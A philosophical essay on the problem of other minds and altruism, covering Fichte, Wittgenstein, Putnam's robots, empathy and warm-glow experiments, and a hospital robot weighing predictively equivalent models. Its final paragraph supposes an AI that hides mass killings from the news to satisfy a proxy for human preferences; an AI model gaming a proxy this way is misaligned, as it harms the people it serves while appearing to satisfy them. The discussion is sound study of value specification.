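Fichte therefore accepts much of what ike says about knowledge but denies that it rules out altruism. One could object that if nobody else exists, the narrator has no duties to anybody else, so he should doubt the duty as much as he doubts the people. But Fichte thinks the command of conscience is more certain than any theory about what exists, and many people are surer that they should pull a drowning child out of a pond than of any philosophical argument.

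But a duty to act does not show that there is anyone to help. A firefighter has a duty to search a burning house for children even if it turns out to be empty. The duty gives her a reason to search but no reason to believe that anyone is inside. Fichte's argument may likewise give the narrator a reason to treat other people as real without giving him any evidence that they are. That might be enough for an altruist, provided the command makes sense. The firefighter understands hers because she knows what it would mean for children to be in the house. If "other people are real" were meaningless, the narrator would not understand the command to treat them as real.

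### Attitudes and acknowledgement

Wittgenstein went further than Fichte, because he doubted that we ordinarily *believe* other people have minds. In the second part of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he says that his attitude towards another man is "an attitude towards a soul", and denies that he holds the opinion that the man has one. When a boy burns his finger and screams, his mother runs the finger under cold water without first rejecting the hypothesis that he is an automaton. It would be strange to say that she had always held the opinion that he wasn't one.

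This is a plausible description of how people treat their children and friends. It is less plausible for crabs, because many people don't know what attitude to take towards a crab in a pot and look for evidence to help them decide. The attitude is also more than a feeling, because it can be right or wrong. Wittgenstein also suggests that pity is a form of conviction that someone else is in pain. If so, the mother's pity can be misplaced, for example if the boy is only pretending.

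The American philosopher Stanley Cavell argued in *Knowing and Acknowledging* (1969) that another person's suffering makes a claim on me, and that knowing about it is not an adequate response. I must also acknowledge it by doing or showing something. A doctor who notes that a patient is in agony and then goes to lunch knows about the pain but fails to acknowledge it. Cavell describes such a failure as the presence of something, such as indifference, exhaustion or coldness, rather than a lack of knowledge.

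In his essay, Schwitzgebel recalls telling his dying father, at the end of a conversation about death, God and doubt, that he thought there was a 99.8 per cent chance that his father existed. He felt that the remark put up a wall between them, and he thinks his father forgave him more than he has been able to forgive himself. A higher number would not have helped. When he told his teenage son, out of nowhere, that he was almost certain the boy existed, it could only be a joke. Schwitzgebel suggests that such remarks are disrespectful because they don't treat the other person as an equal. He finds it much less offensive to say that we might *all* be living in a short-lived simulation.

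Cavell's distinction explains why the remark hurt, since the father presumably wanted something from his son other than an accurate estimate. But a hurtful remark can report a reasonable credence. The distinction also doesn't imply that altruists can do without knowledge. Cavell gives the example of a guest who can't acknowledge that she is late without knowing it, though she may know it and not acknowledge it. If pain is similar, anyone who acknowledges another person's pain knows about it, and Ike would say that nobody ever has such knowledge. Cavell thinks the sceptic is looking for a kind of certainty that we don't need, but someone unconvinced by this can rely on a credence and still respond to the pain as generously as he likes.

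### Putnam's robots

Hilary Putnam wanted to replace the question of whether a being is conscious with a question about how to treat it, at least for certain robots. In *Robots* (1964), he imagines a robot called Oscar whose psychology is the same as ours. The best explanation of Oscar's behaviour uses the same psychological states and laws as the best explanation of ours, although Oscar's parts are different. This is a stronger condition than behaving like a human being.

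Putnam finds that the arguments for and against the claim that Oscar, a robot, is conscious all fail. He rejects the argument that a robot only plays back its programmer's wit, as a record plays music, because Oscar can learn and may make jokes that its programmer never thought of. He also rejects the argument that a manufactured thing can't be conscious, because we would not conclude that we feel nothing if we discovered that superintelligent creators had manufactured *us*. On the other side, he can't find any rule of English that someone would break by denying that Oscar is conscious.

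Putnam also rejects the conclusion that Oscar either is or isn't conscious and that we can never know which. He imagines that robots like Oscar build robots of their own, which they regard as mere machines. A robot philosopher can picture being one of these machines, and may conclude that they might have sensations, although he could never find out. Putnam thinks we can see that the philosopher is mistaken, because he already has the physical and psychological facts about the machines and we have no reason to think he is missing a further one. Putnam says we are in the same position with Oscar.

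Putnam concludes that whether robots are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". We can decide to accept them as fellow members of our linguistic community, and then find out whether one of them is in pain as we would with one another. Or we can decide to treat them as machines, in which case nothing will count as their being conscious. Until we decide, "Oscar is conscious" has no truth value. Putnam compares this sentence to "the present King of France is bald", which we understand although, on its normal interpretation, it is neither true nor false. He would prefer to accept the robots, because he thinks discriminating against them for having hard bodies would be as silly as discriminating against people for the colour of their skin.

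*Mere Robots and Others*, a comment printed after Putnam's paper, links his view to Wittgenstein's remark about an attitude towards a soul. It endorses the view's lesson for the problem of other minds, with some misgivings, but calls Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote". It also suggests we might helplessly accept a robot that talked incessantly as one of us, "whatever it amounts to", if we met one.

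If Putnam is right, an altruist can't use a credence to decide how to treat Oscar. The altruist might say there is a 30 per cent chance that Oscar feels pain, but until we make our decision, there is no fact about whether Oscar does. So the altruist can't do the calculation that worked for the woman in the café.

But someone who thinks that Oscar may feel pain will probably think the same of the robots that Oscar's kind builds. On that view, the robot philosopher was right to wonder. Putnam allows that robots may have properties that we can't detect, and says only that nobody has given us a reason to think so.

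Putnam's comparison with skin colour also raises a difficulty. Racial discrimination is wrong partly because people of every colour can suffer, and they could suffer before anyone decided to treat them as equals. Putnam can reply that the robots' psychology is also a fact, and a good reason to accept them. But an altruist still needs to know whether this kind of psychology is enough for suffering, and deciding whom to include in our community doesn't seem to answer that question.

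### Devotion to a doll

Suppose a man looks after a doll as if it were his daughter. He talks to it, sits up with it when he thinks it has a fever, and heats its bedroom all winter, while the girl next door goes cold because her parents can't afford coal. His attitude towards the doll is an attitude towards a soul. He responds to what he takes to be its suffering, and he has decided to treat it as one of the family. But most people would say he is making a mistake, because the doll can't feel the cold.

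Wittgenstein can agree without appealing to anything hidden. In section 281 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he says we can attribute sensations only to a living human being and to what resembles or behaves like one. In the next section, he describes our talk of a doll's pain as a secondary use of the concept, and asks us to imagine people who pitied *only* dolls. An ordinary doll doesn't shiver or complain, so the man has overlooked something that anyone can see.

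Now suppose that a toymaker gradually improves the doll until it shivers, complains of the cold and thanks the man for the fire. The man is then no longer overlooking anything in its behaviour. Whether he is wasting the coal depends on whether the doll feels the cold. Someone who says that only our attitudes matter here can call his devotion unusual, or a poor use of coal by his neighbours' standards, but can't say that the doll gets nothing from it.

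Putnam might say that a doll with the right psychology calls for a decision. But toymakers can also copy the outward signs without the psychology, so the man needs to find out how the doll works before he decides anything, and he can't learn that from his devotion.

People can also make the opposite mistake. Kate Bainbridge's carers treated her as someone who felt nothing, and their attitude was as sincere as the man's. They were wrong because the suction hurt her during the months when nobody around her believed it did.

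## Whether people's altruism extends to outcomes they will never observe

The man in the café thinks he is paying for the woman's sake, but he could be wrong about his own motives. Perhaps he wants to see her face relax, or to go home believing that her hand has stopped hurting. If everyone who helps is like this, altruism can be fully restated in terms of the altruist's own experience. Psychologists and economists have tested whether helpers are like this with experiments in which they never learn the result of their help, or in which their gifts make no difference to the recipient.

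These experiments depend on a distinction between ultimate goals, which people pursue for their own sake, and goals they pursue only as a means to something else. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, point out that altruists can enjoy succeeding, as long as the enjoyment is a consequence of reaching the goal and not the goal itself.

We can't observe which of a person's goals is ultimate, but we can often infer it from what they do when they can reach one goal without the other. In Batson and Shaw's example, music-loving Suzie is unusually attentive to her well-off colleague Frank, who can't tell whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John, which suggests she wanted the concert. Similarly, if people help others only to have a certain experience, we would expect them to help less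 when helping won't provide it, or when they can get it more easily in another way.

### The pleasure of seeing someone recover

In 1989, the psychologists Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed the empathic-joy hypothesis, which holds that people who feel empathy for someone in need offer help because they look forward to sharing that person's joy when things improve. The psychologist Daniel Batson defended a rival, the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that empathy makes people want the other person to be better off for that person's own sake. By "empathy" he means feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness.

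Empathic joy is harder to rule out as a motive than pride in having helped. In an earlier experiment, Batson and colleagues led participants to expect that they could save someone from electric shocks, then told some of them that chance had already removed the threat. Among participants who felt high empathy, mood improved whenever the person was safe, whether or not they had helped. This is evidence against pride as the motive, but the empathic-joy hypothesis predicts the same result, because it holds that the pleasure comes from learning that the person is safe, whatever the cause.

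Smith, Keating and Stotland compared people feeling low and high empathy for someone in need, and told only some of each group that they would later learn whether the person's situation improved. If people help in order to feel empathic joy, the pleasure of sharing in another person's relief, empathy should increase helping only when they expect this feedback. If they help because they want the person to recover, empathy should increase helping either way.

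Batson and Shaw report that empathy increased helping whether or not participants expected feedback, which favours altruism. But a check on the experimental manipulation had failed, so Smith and colleagues set this result aside. They instead subtracted each participant's self-reported distress from their self-reported empathy and split the participants at the median score. Among those who expected no feedback, participants above the median helped no more than those below it, as the empathic-joy hypothesis predicts.

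Neither analysis is very convincing. The first relies on a manipulation that may not have worked. The second compares people grouped by their own reports, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Batson and Shaw doubted that the difference score was a valid measure in this procedure. They thought the results slightly favoured altruism, but had little confidence in that conclusion and said the hypothesis needed more testing.

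Batson and colleagues reported three further experiments in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). In the first, they again gave people a chance to help a young woman in need and told only some of them that they would hear whether she had improved. In the other two, participants had no chance to help. They learned about someone in need and then chose between hearing a second interview with that person and hearing an interview with someone else. Before choosing, they read what they believed was an expert's estimate that the person had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of having improved substantially by the second interview.

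An invented example shows why these percentages matter. Suppose good news would be worth 10 units of pleasure to a participant and bad news would cost her 5. Her expected pleasure from the second interview is then:

- at 20 per cent, (0.2 × 10) − (0.8 × 5) = −2
- at 50 per cent, (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 5) = 2.5
- at 80 per cent, (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 5) = 7

The empathic-joy hypothesis predicts that people who feel high empathy will avoid hearing from the person again when improvement is unlikely, and will choose to do so more often as the chance of improvement rises. People who felt high empathy did not show this steady rise, though they chose to hear from the person again more often than people who felt low empathy did. Only the low-empathy group showed any sign of the rise, and it was marginally significant. The feedback experiment also failed to fit the hypothesis.

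The interview experiments are good evidence that people who feel empathy are not just hoping for good news. But the participants were choosing whether to hear news, so the experiments did not involve an unobserved outcome. Someone who expects bad news might still ask for it to end the suspense, which is also a wish about her own experience. The feedback experiments are closer to the altruist's case, since some of the helpers expected never to learn whether they had succeeded.

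Even those helpers could go home *believing* that the woman was probably better off. If they wanted this comforting belief, withholding feedback would have made them less confident in it but would not have removed the whole reward.

### Leaving without helping

Another series of experiments tested whether people help in order to stop feeling upset. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes one from 1981, in which students watched what they took to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. After the second trial, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the students had a chance to take her place. The experimenters told some students that they would have to watch eight more trials if they refused, and others that they could leave. To produce high or low empathy, the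 experimenters showed each student a questionnaire that made Elaine's values look either very similar to the student's own or very different.

A student who wants only to stop watching should leave when she can. Students with low empathy tended to leave, but those with high empathy usually offered to take the shocks even when they were free to go. Several other experiments found the same pattern. In one exception, where the experimenters described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even people who felt a lot of empathy were more likely to leave. This result is compatible with altruism, because a person can want to help someone and want even more to avoid pain.

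An egoist can reply that leaving the room doesn't stop people thinking about what they saw. Someone who abandons her distressed mother will hardly feel better once she is out of the building, and the students who felt most for Elaine may have expected to go on worrying about her. Stocks and colleagues tested this objection in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could escape, both physically and psychologically. People who felt more empathy still helped more, even when they believed the memory would not trouble them much.

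This result bears more directly on the altruist's case than the original experiment does. A student who walks out on Elaine no longer sees her suffering but still believes she is suffering, whereas a student who expects to stop thinking about Elaine can also expect that belief to stop distressing her. If the second student helps anyway, she probably isn't doing it to avoid the distress of seeing Elaine suffer or thinking about it.

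Batson concluded that no known egoistic explanation or combination of explanations could account for all the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his research impressive but not conclusive, partly because many people believe in a God who sees what they do in secret and may punish them for it, during their lives or after death. Sealed envelopes and anonymous forms can't remove that expectation. Someone who expects judgement after death may help a stranger for the sake of her own future experience, even if she never hears of the stranger again. The motive might also be neither egoistic nor altruistic, such as a wish to follow a moral principle or a social norm.

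In *Unto Others* (2000), Batson complained that the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson had understated the evidence. He said experiments had already ruled out the new egoistic explanations they offered. Many of these experiments were small, but a 2018 study of 680 people by McAuliffe and colleagues clearly confirmed the link between empathy and helping. Egoists can accept that empathy leads people to help and still dispute why it does.

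### Gifts that make no difference to the charity

Economists use "warm glow" for the good feeling people get from giving, independent of what the gift achieves. To them, a pure altruist gives only for the sake of other people's wellbeing, and *Mixed Feelings* defines impure altruism as a combination of the two motives.

Crumpler and Grossman (2008), in *An experimental test of warm glow giving*, removed the pure altruist's reason to give by fixing the total amount the charity would receive. Each participant received some money and could donate part of it to a charity of her choice. The experimenter reduced his own contribution by a dollar for every dollar she gave. If the total was $20 and she donated $4, the experimenter would contribute $16 and the charity would still get $20.

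About 57 per cent of participants gave something, and the average donation was 20 per cent of the money they had received. If they understood the arrangement, they knew their gift made no difference, so they can't have given in order to help the charity or to believe they had helped it. Wanting someone to recover, wanting to see her recover and wanting to give are therefore three different motives.

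But the donors did benefit someone, because every dollar they gave saved the experimenters a dollar. *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving* tested whether kindness to the experimenters could explain the donations. It used three versions of the task, with the money going to the experimenters, to a charity with Crumpler and Grossman's offset, or to a charity with no offset. Giving under an offset can show that some people like to give, but the third version is needed to show how much they give when the charity gains from it.

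A more common test measures "crowd-out", the amount by which people reduce their gifts when a charity receives more from elsewhere. In the simplest case, a pure altruist who wants a shelter to have $10 gives $10 if others give nothing, $6 if others give $4, and nothing if others give $10. Someone who gives only for the warm glow gives the same amount each time. Most experiments find partial crowd-out, which economists usually take as evidence of impure altruism.

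Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, point out that a single measurement of this kind is ambiguous, because crowd-out depends on how much the charity already has. A simple model makes this clear. Let *g* be a woman's gift to the shelter and *Y* the total that other people give. Suppose she chooses *g* to maximise

(money she keeps) + 10 ln(*g* + *Y*) + 2 ln(*g*)

The second term represents her concern for the shelter and the third represents her warm glow. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra dollar count for less than the one before. Her best gift is the one at which the next dollar is worth exactly as much to her given away as kept, so that 10/(*g* + *Y*) + 2/*g* = 1. Solving this for *g* gives:

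| Others give | She gives | Shelter receives |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| $10 | $5.58 | $15.58 |
| $40 | $2.61 | $42.61 |
| $50 | $2.47 | $52.47 |

She reduces her gift by about 64 cents for each extra dollar when others raise their giving from nothing to $10, but by only about 1 cent when they raise it from $40 to $50. Her preferences are the same in both cases, but once the shelter has plenty of money, it hardly needs hers, so the pleasure of giving is nearly all that still motivates her. An economist who studied only the second change might wrongly conclude that she always gives almost entirely for the warm glow.

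Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues measured crowd-out (how much people reduce their gifts when others give) at several levels of giving and found evidence consistent with impure altruism. In that model, a woman who donates to a shelter gives less when strangers help it, although she may never go there or meet anyone who sleeps in it. She therefore seems to care about more than having given.

She could still be another kind of egoist, one who wants only to *believe* that the shelter has enough. News of other people's gifts would then reassure her, and she would reduce her own gift by the same amount. As with the brother and the forged letter, we can tell whether she wants the belief or the outcome only from choices in which she could get one without the other.

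### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines a machine that can give you any experiences you like. You would be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, but you would think you were really making a friend or writing a great novel. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do certain things and be certain kinds of people, not just have the experience of it. If he is right, some of our desires are about more than our own experience.

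People might also refuse to enter an experience machine because they are wary of large changes. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine that a stranger tells them they are already in a machine, plugged in by mistake. They can return to reality or stay and forget the conversation. In one version, they are really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and 87 per cent of students chose to stay. In another, they are really rich artists living in Monaco, and 50 per cent stayed. When the stranger said nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent stayed.

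If people refused Nozick's machine only because they value reality, most should have chosen to leave De Brigard's machine, at least when their real life was in Monaco. The results suggest that many people prefer to keep the life they have. But they may have other reasons too, and about half of the students chose a reality they knew nothing about.

Dan Weijers reported in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014) that 84 per cent of the people he surveyed refused an offer like Nozick's original one. He then tried to remove the influence of familiarity by asking for advice about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Slightly more than half of respondents thought the stranger would do best to choose the machine. In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that people were more willing to take a pill that gave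 them pleasant experiences than to connect to a machine.

These studies are weaker evidence about altruism than they might seem. Nozick stipulated that other people could plug in too, so nobody would need to stay unplugged to look after them. Weijers told respondents to ignore any effects on the stranger's family and friends. De Brigard's story comes closer to testing altruism, because it implies that everyone the students knew was part of the program. The students who stayed may not have cared whether their friends had minds, but they may also have disbelieved the stranger in his story, or preferred familiar company to none.

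A better test would change only what happens outside the machine. Suppose a father has to enter one of two machines. In either one, he will forget the choice, and it will seem to him that his sick daughter recovers and has a happy life. If he enters the first, doctors outside will cure her. If he enters the second, they will leave her untreated, but his simulated life will be slightly more pleasant. A father who cares only about his future experience should choose the second, but most parents would probably choose the first.

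An egoist could say that the father chooses the first machine to avoid feeling guilty while he decides. But the guilt would last only until he forgot the choice, and he gives up a little pleasure every day for the rest of his life to avoid it. If he understands this and still chooses the first machine, the much simpler explanation is that he wants his daughter to get well.

### A verificationist's reading of the results

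A careful verificationist can accept all of this evidence, because his restatement of altruism also counts observations that the altruist will never make. Even if the helpers in the feedback experiments expected no news of the young woman, her friends could have seen whether she was happier, and the experimenter could have telephoned her. The father's daughter will tell her doctors how she feels. In each case, the verificationist can say that the helper wants those possible observations to turn out well.

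The results do count against the cruder view that people care only about what they themselves will experience. Batson and Shaw's definition of a goal sounds a little like that view, since they say that someone with a goal desires "some change in his or her experienced world". But in their definition of altruism, the altruist wants a change in *another* organism's world. A verificationist may ask what this means, and an experiment that presupposes the other person's world can't settle that question.

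None of the students had to consider a mind whose existence nobody could verify. They assumed that Elaine could feel pain and disagreed only about whether to take her place. Elaine was working with the experimenters, and the students were watching a scripted recording. Those who volunteered were trying to end pain that did not exist, but their motive was as altruistic as if the shocks had been real. So an altruistic motive is not evidence that the pain it aims to end exists, and it can hardly be evidence that "she is in pain" means more than a verificationist allows.

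Suppose psychologists found people who would give up a day's pay for someone whose suffering could never leave any trace, like the victim in the sealed black box. A strong verificationist could say that these people had a goal that makes no sense. People sometimes devote themselves to such goals. For centuries, amateurs tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses, which mathematicians have proved impossible.

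But if these people were pursuing a meaningless goal, then premise 5, that no mind can do so, is false. To keep the premise, the verificationist has to say that they wanted something else, such as the warm glow of having given up the money. Psychologists could test that claim about their motives by offering them a cheaper way to get the same glow.

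## Models that predict the same experiences but contain different minds

The engineers who designed the hospital robot gave it only one world-model, so they never had to agree about what its pain variable described. If the robot had to weigh two models that make exactly the same predictions, and only one of them contained anyone's pain, the engineers would have to decide how much weight to give each. They could not determine those weights by any test on the ward.

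### Two models of one patient

Two world-models are predictively equivalent if they agree on the probability of every possible observation, whatever the agent does. For example, two models of a patient with a burned hand can be predictively equivalent. In the feeling model, she is in pain. When a nurse moves her, she cries out with probability 0.8 if she is in pain and 0.1 if she isn't, and treatment has a 0.9 chance of ending the pain. The automaton model replaces the pain with an unfelt inner state that has the same causes, effects and probabilities.

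In both models, the probability of a cry is 0.8 if the robot does nothing and (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.17 if it treats her. We can extend both models to cover everything she might say and everything a brain scan might show, and keep their predictions identical by copying each probability from one model into the other.

Most automata in stories are not this good. If a cheap one cried out with probability 0.4, a single cry would double the odds that the patient was not one of them, and the robot could soon settle the matter by watching her. But watching can't help it choose between the feeling model and the automaton model. Suppose its credence in the feeling model is 0.9 and she cries out. By Bayes' rule, its new credence is:

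(0.9 × 0.8) / ((0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.8)) = 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9

A probability that started at 0.5 would have stayed at 0.5. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation in one model divided by its probability in the other, is 0.8/0.8 = 1. It is also 1 for silence, for a request for morphine and for any series of observations of any length. A better experiment wouldn't help, because the models make the same predictions about every experiment.

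This difficulty also arises outside the study of minds. Sober (2000) remarks in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* that anyone who thinks science can never choose between hypotheses that predict the same observations will think so in psychology too. A physicist can usually leave such a choice open, but the robot has to decide whether to treat the patient.

### How the prior affects treatment

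The robot's world-directed goal subtracts 10 points if the patient is left in pain and 2 points if the robot gives treatment. If the robot assigns probability *p* to the feeling model, the expected score is −2 − (*p* × 0.1 × 10) for treatment and −10*p* for doing nothing.

| Credence in the feeling model | Treatment | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −2.9 | −9 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −5 |
| 0.1 | −2.1 | −1 |

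The robot treats her if *p* is above 2/9, or about 0.22. The man in the café faced a similar threshold, but no experience could move an agent across this one. Two robots with credences of 0.9 and 0.1 could agree about every entry in a century of shared records and still disagree about whether to treat the next patient.

An instrumentalist might answer that the prior is part of the robot's goal, so an engineer who sets it is only choosing how much the robot cares. A robot with a credence of 0.9 in the feeling model that subtracts 10 points for pain gets the same expected scores as a robot that is certain of that model and subtracts 9. Since the credence never changes, the two will always act alike. By the same arithmetic, the robot with a credence of 0.1 acts like one that is certain its patients suffer but subtracts only 1 point for their pain.

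That is right about the robots' behaviour in this choice, but doubt and indifference differ in people. A nurse who doubted that her patient felt anything would be horrified to learn that the patient did, whereas an indifferent nurse would already have known.

### Goals that give both models the same score

ike has a simpler suggestion. In *This Territory Does Not Exist*, he says that decision theory should not depend on incoherent claims. If the models differ only in an incoherent claim, a sensible goal should give them equal scores. A short proof shows what this requirement costs.

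1. Let *M* be a world-model, and let *P*ₘ be the complete list of probabilities it gives to observations, for every course of action. Let *V*(*M*, *a*) be the score that a goal gives to a course of action *a* if *M* is the model.
2. Suppose the goal gives equal scores to predictively equivalent models. Then whenever two models have the same list, *V* is the same for both.
3. So anyone who knows the list and the course of action can work out the score, without knowing anything else about the model. *V*(*M*, *a*) is therefore a function of *P*ₘ and *a* alone.
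4. The feeling model and the automaton model have the same list. Whatever the goal subtracts for the patient's pain, it must also subtract for the state that nobody feels.

A robot whose goal meets the requirement can still reject masking, because the list includes the probabilities of observations after actions the robot will never take. Its goal can include everything in the careful verificationist's restatement of altruism, but not a preference for relieving a woman over relieving a perfect automaton.

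Some of the mathematics of ideal agents includes this requirement in its definitions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define an environment as a function that gives the probability of an agent's percepts for each series of actions. The feeling model and the automaton model are the same environment under that definition. Their agent can have many different utility functions, but each assigns utilities to histories of actions and percepts. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) acknowledges that defining utility on perceptions is like assuming that a person cares about "his or her perception of his or her family and friends" rather than the family and friends themselves.

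The proof doesn't establish whether we should accept the requirement. A strong verificationist will accept it because he thinks there is no real difference between the two models. A realist altruist will reject it because the models differ on whether the patient is suffering, but he then needs a prior that can't come from evidence.

### Choosing the simpler model

One way to get a prior is to prefer simpler models. Solomonoff induction, the method ike uses to predict his experiences, makes this precise. It imagines a universal computer, which can run any program, and feeds it a program written by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The probability of an observed string *x* is then:

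M(*x*) = the sum, over every program whose output begins with *x*, of 2^(−length of the program)

*Algorithmic Information Theory* describes this weighting as a compromise between Occam's razor, which favours simple explanations, and a principle of Epicurus, which keeps every explanation that is consistent with the data. A program three bits shorter than another gets eight times its weight. If the feeling model were three bits shorter than the automaton model, it would have 8/9 of their combined weight, which is more than enough for the robot to treat the patient.

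A realist can argue that the program that contains other minds is likely to be shorter, because "injuries like this hurt" is a simpler law than "injuries like this hurt in my body and nobody else's". As *Belief in the Implied Invisible* explains, Solomonoff induction penalises the length of a program, not the number of things it describes. Once a program contains the laws for one galaxy, describing a billion more doesn't make it longer. Similarly, once it contains a law that makes one person's burns hurt, it can include everyone else's pain without getting longer.

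An exemption for my body may add little code, though, because a program that predicts my experiences already has to pick out my body from all the others, and the exemption could reuse that code. A deeper problem is that the program only has to print the right observations, so it can be shorter if it doesn't specify which of its internal states anyone feels. The shortest program may therefore be neither the feeling model nor the automaton model. Simplicity is a reason to believe in other people's pain only if we have already decided that a model should include a law about who feels what.

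The lengths also depend on the choice of computer. A programmer could design one with a short built-in instruction for "nobody else feels anything". *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) reports that priors based on different universal computers converge in their predictions as data accumulate, though computable approximations to them don't always do so. This convergence doesn't help the robot, because its two models already make the same predictions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives two examples of universal priors that make an ideal agent misbehave drastically, and finds that the agent can keep its initial bias indefinitely because it doesn't explore enough. In the robot's case, no amount of exploration would correct a bias towards the automaton model.

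ike finds it "somewhat ironic" that Yudkowsky brings up Solomonoff induction, because it is explicitly a model for prediction. It averages the predictions of many programs containing many different things, and ike says it works without a notion that "some maps are real". If we took all its programs seriously as descriptions, he adds, we should have to say that everything mathematically possible exists.

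This reading has good support. Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff induction* that we can treat such an average as a way of pooling predictors. The average's total loss, on a standard measure of inaccuracy, never exceeds that of any predictor in the pool by more than a fixed amount, which depends on that predictor's starting weight. With a weight of 1/8, the excess is at most 3 bits, whatever the data. This guarantee holds even if none of the predictors is true. Wyeth and Hutter likewise describe a view on which the average is just an effective way of combining predictions.

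But if a weight of 0.9 only measures how much to rely on a model's predictions, it isn't a 90 per cent chance that the patient is in pain. An engineer can still choose to make the robot multiply pain by 0.9, but to claim that this reflects how likely the patient is to be suffering, the engineer needs realism and a reason to think that simpler models are more likely to be true. ike denies that there is such a reason, since "a simpler map implies nothing about the territory".

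Sober offers a kind of simplicity that doesn't depend on a computer. Suppose I cry out because I am in pain, and the woman in the café also cries out, perhaps because of some other mechanism. If we inherited this behaviour from a common ancestor, a single evolutionary change could have given us both pain, while different mechanisms would have required at least two changes. The more parsimonious hypothesis is therefore that we share the same mechanism.

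He adds that my own case is evidence about hers only if we make background assumptions of this sort. Parsimony would not favour a shared mechanism if the behaviour had evolved twice, so it gives us no reason to attribute pain to a robot that groans. It also does not obviously favour either of the patient's two models, because both contain the same mechanism. A realist has to add that being in pain is a trait we inherit with the mechanism, and an instrumentalist has no reason to add this.

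### Valuing what the models share

The robot could avoid the choice by caring about something that both models contain. In both, burns cause a state that makes the patient cry out and that ends when she is treated. If the goal subtracts 10 points for any state that fits this pattern, the robot will treat her whichever model it uses.

This approach treats "pain" somewhat as the statistician Brian Everitt treated "verbal ability". In a passage quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), he says that describing verbal ability as what certain tests have in common is shorthand for the correlations between their results. He thought such hidden variables could be extremely helpful but would never be more than what the observed variables contained.

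An engineer can design a robot to value the pattern of behavior itself, which requires no view about what exists. But the robot will then do as much to help a perfect automaton as a woman in agony. If both were groaning and the robot had only one dose of painkiller, it would have no reason to give it to the woman.

A philosopher who thinks that pain *is* this pattern will deny that anything is lost. On this view, the automaton model is wrong to say that the patient feels no pain, just as it would be wrong to say that a glass of H₂O contains no water. But choosing a goal for a robot doesn't make this claim about pain true.

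Someone who values the pattern must also specify how much of the patient's internal workings it includes. A third model might have no state between the burn and the cry, only a table listing what she will do in every situation. If a scan could reveal the table, the robot could test for it. But if the table also supplied the scan results, the third model would make the same predictions as the others. By the proof above, a goal that had to score predictively equivalent models equally couldn't then penalise the inner state without also penalising the table.

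### Stipulating a standard model

Alternatively, the designer could choose the feeling model and tell the robot to use it for scoring, much as people once defined the metre as the length of a particular metal bar. The robot would need no prior about who feels what, and it would prefer relieving the patient to masking her pain.

Some choices of model seem worse than others, even when the models make the same predictions. A designer could stipulate a model in which patients in odd-numbered beds feel nothing. Its predictions would be unchanged, but a robot that used it would leave half the ward untreated. Most people would say that the designer had made a terrible mistake. An instrumentalist can detest the stipulation and refuse to build the robot. But if someone asks him why the stipulation is so bad, the natural answer is that those patients are in pain, and he has to explain what that means.

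A stipulated model may also turn out to predict badly. The robot will then need a better model, which may not contain what the robot's goal refers to.

### When the old variable disappears

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal is defined in terms of its old world-model and has no clear meaning in its new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the term and gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent's model contains only classical physics, and it calculates temperature from the movement of atoms. If its designers replace that model with a quantum one whose basic terms don't include atoms, the agent no longer has a way to score outcomes.

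A goal defined by percepts avoids an ontological crisis because the agent's possible percepts stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. So goals that are safe in this way leave out the welfare of other minds, which is what the altruist cares about.

His own method translates the goal by looking for a map from the new model's states to the old model's, and another map back, that let either model replace the other in predicting what the agent will observe and what its actions will do. The agent then scores a new state by looking up the old states that correspond to it.

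He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, so the agent still wanted to go to the right-hand end.

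The matches were less clear in the middle of the corridor. The program matched the new third square to the old second and third squares with probabilities of about one half each, and the new fourth square to the old third. If the agent had wanted to stand on the old third square, the translated goal would give the new fourth square a score of 1 and the new third square about 0.5. A robot that replaced its single pain variable with a detailed model of the brain might face many such partial matches. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models.

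He requires the map to depend on the structure of the models and not on how anyone has labelled their states. The feeling model and the automaton model of the patient have the same structure, so a robot that moved from the first to the second would match the unfelt state to pain and go on treating her, as it would if it valued the pattern the two models share. Someone who values that pattern will welcome this result, but someone who cares about feeling will object that the method doesn't account for the loss of feeling between the two models.

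### The pointers problem

The AI researcher John Wentworth described a more general version of the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He observes that people's goals are mostly about the world itself, since they want others to be happy and not just to look happy. An AI that asked people to rank pictures of possible worlds might learn only that they dislike news of mass killings, and keep the killings out of the news.

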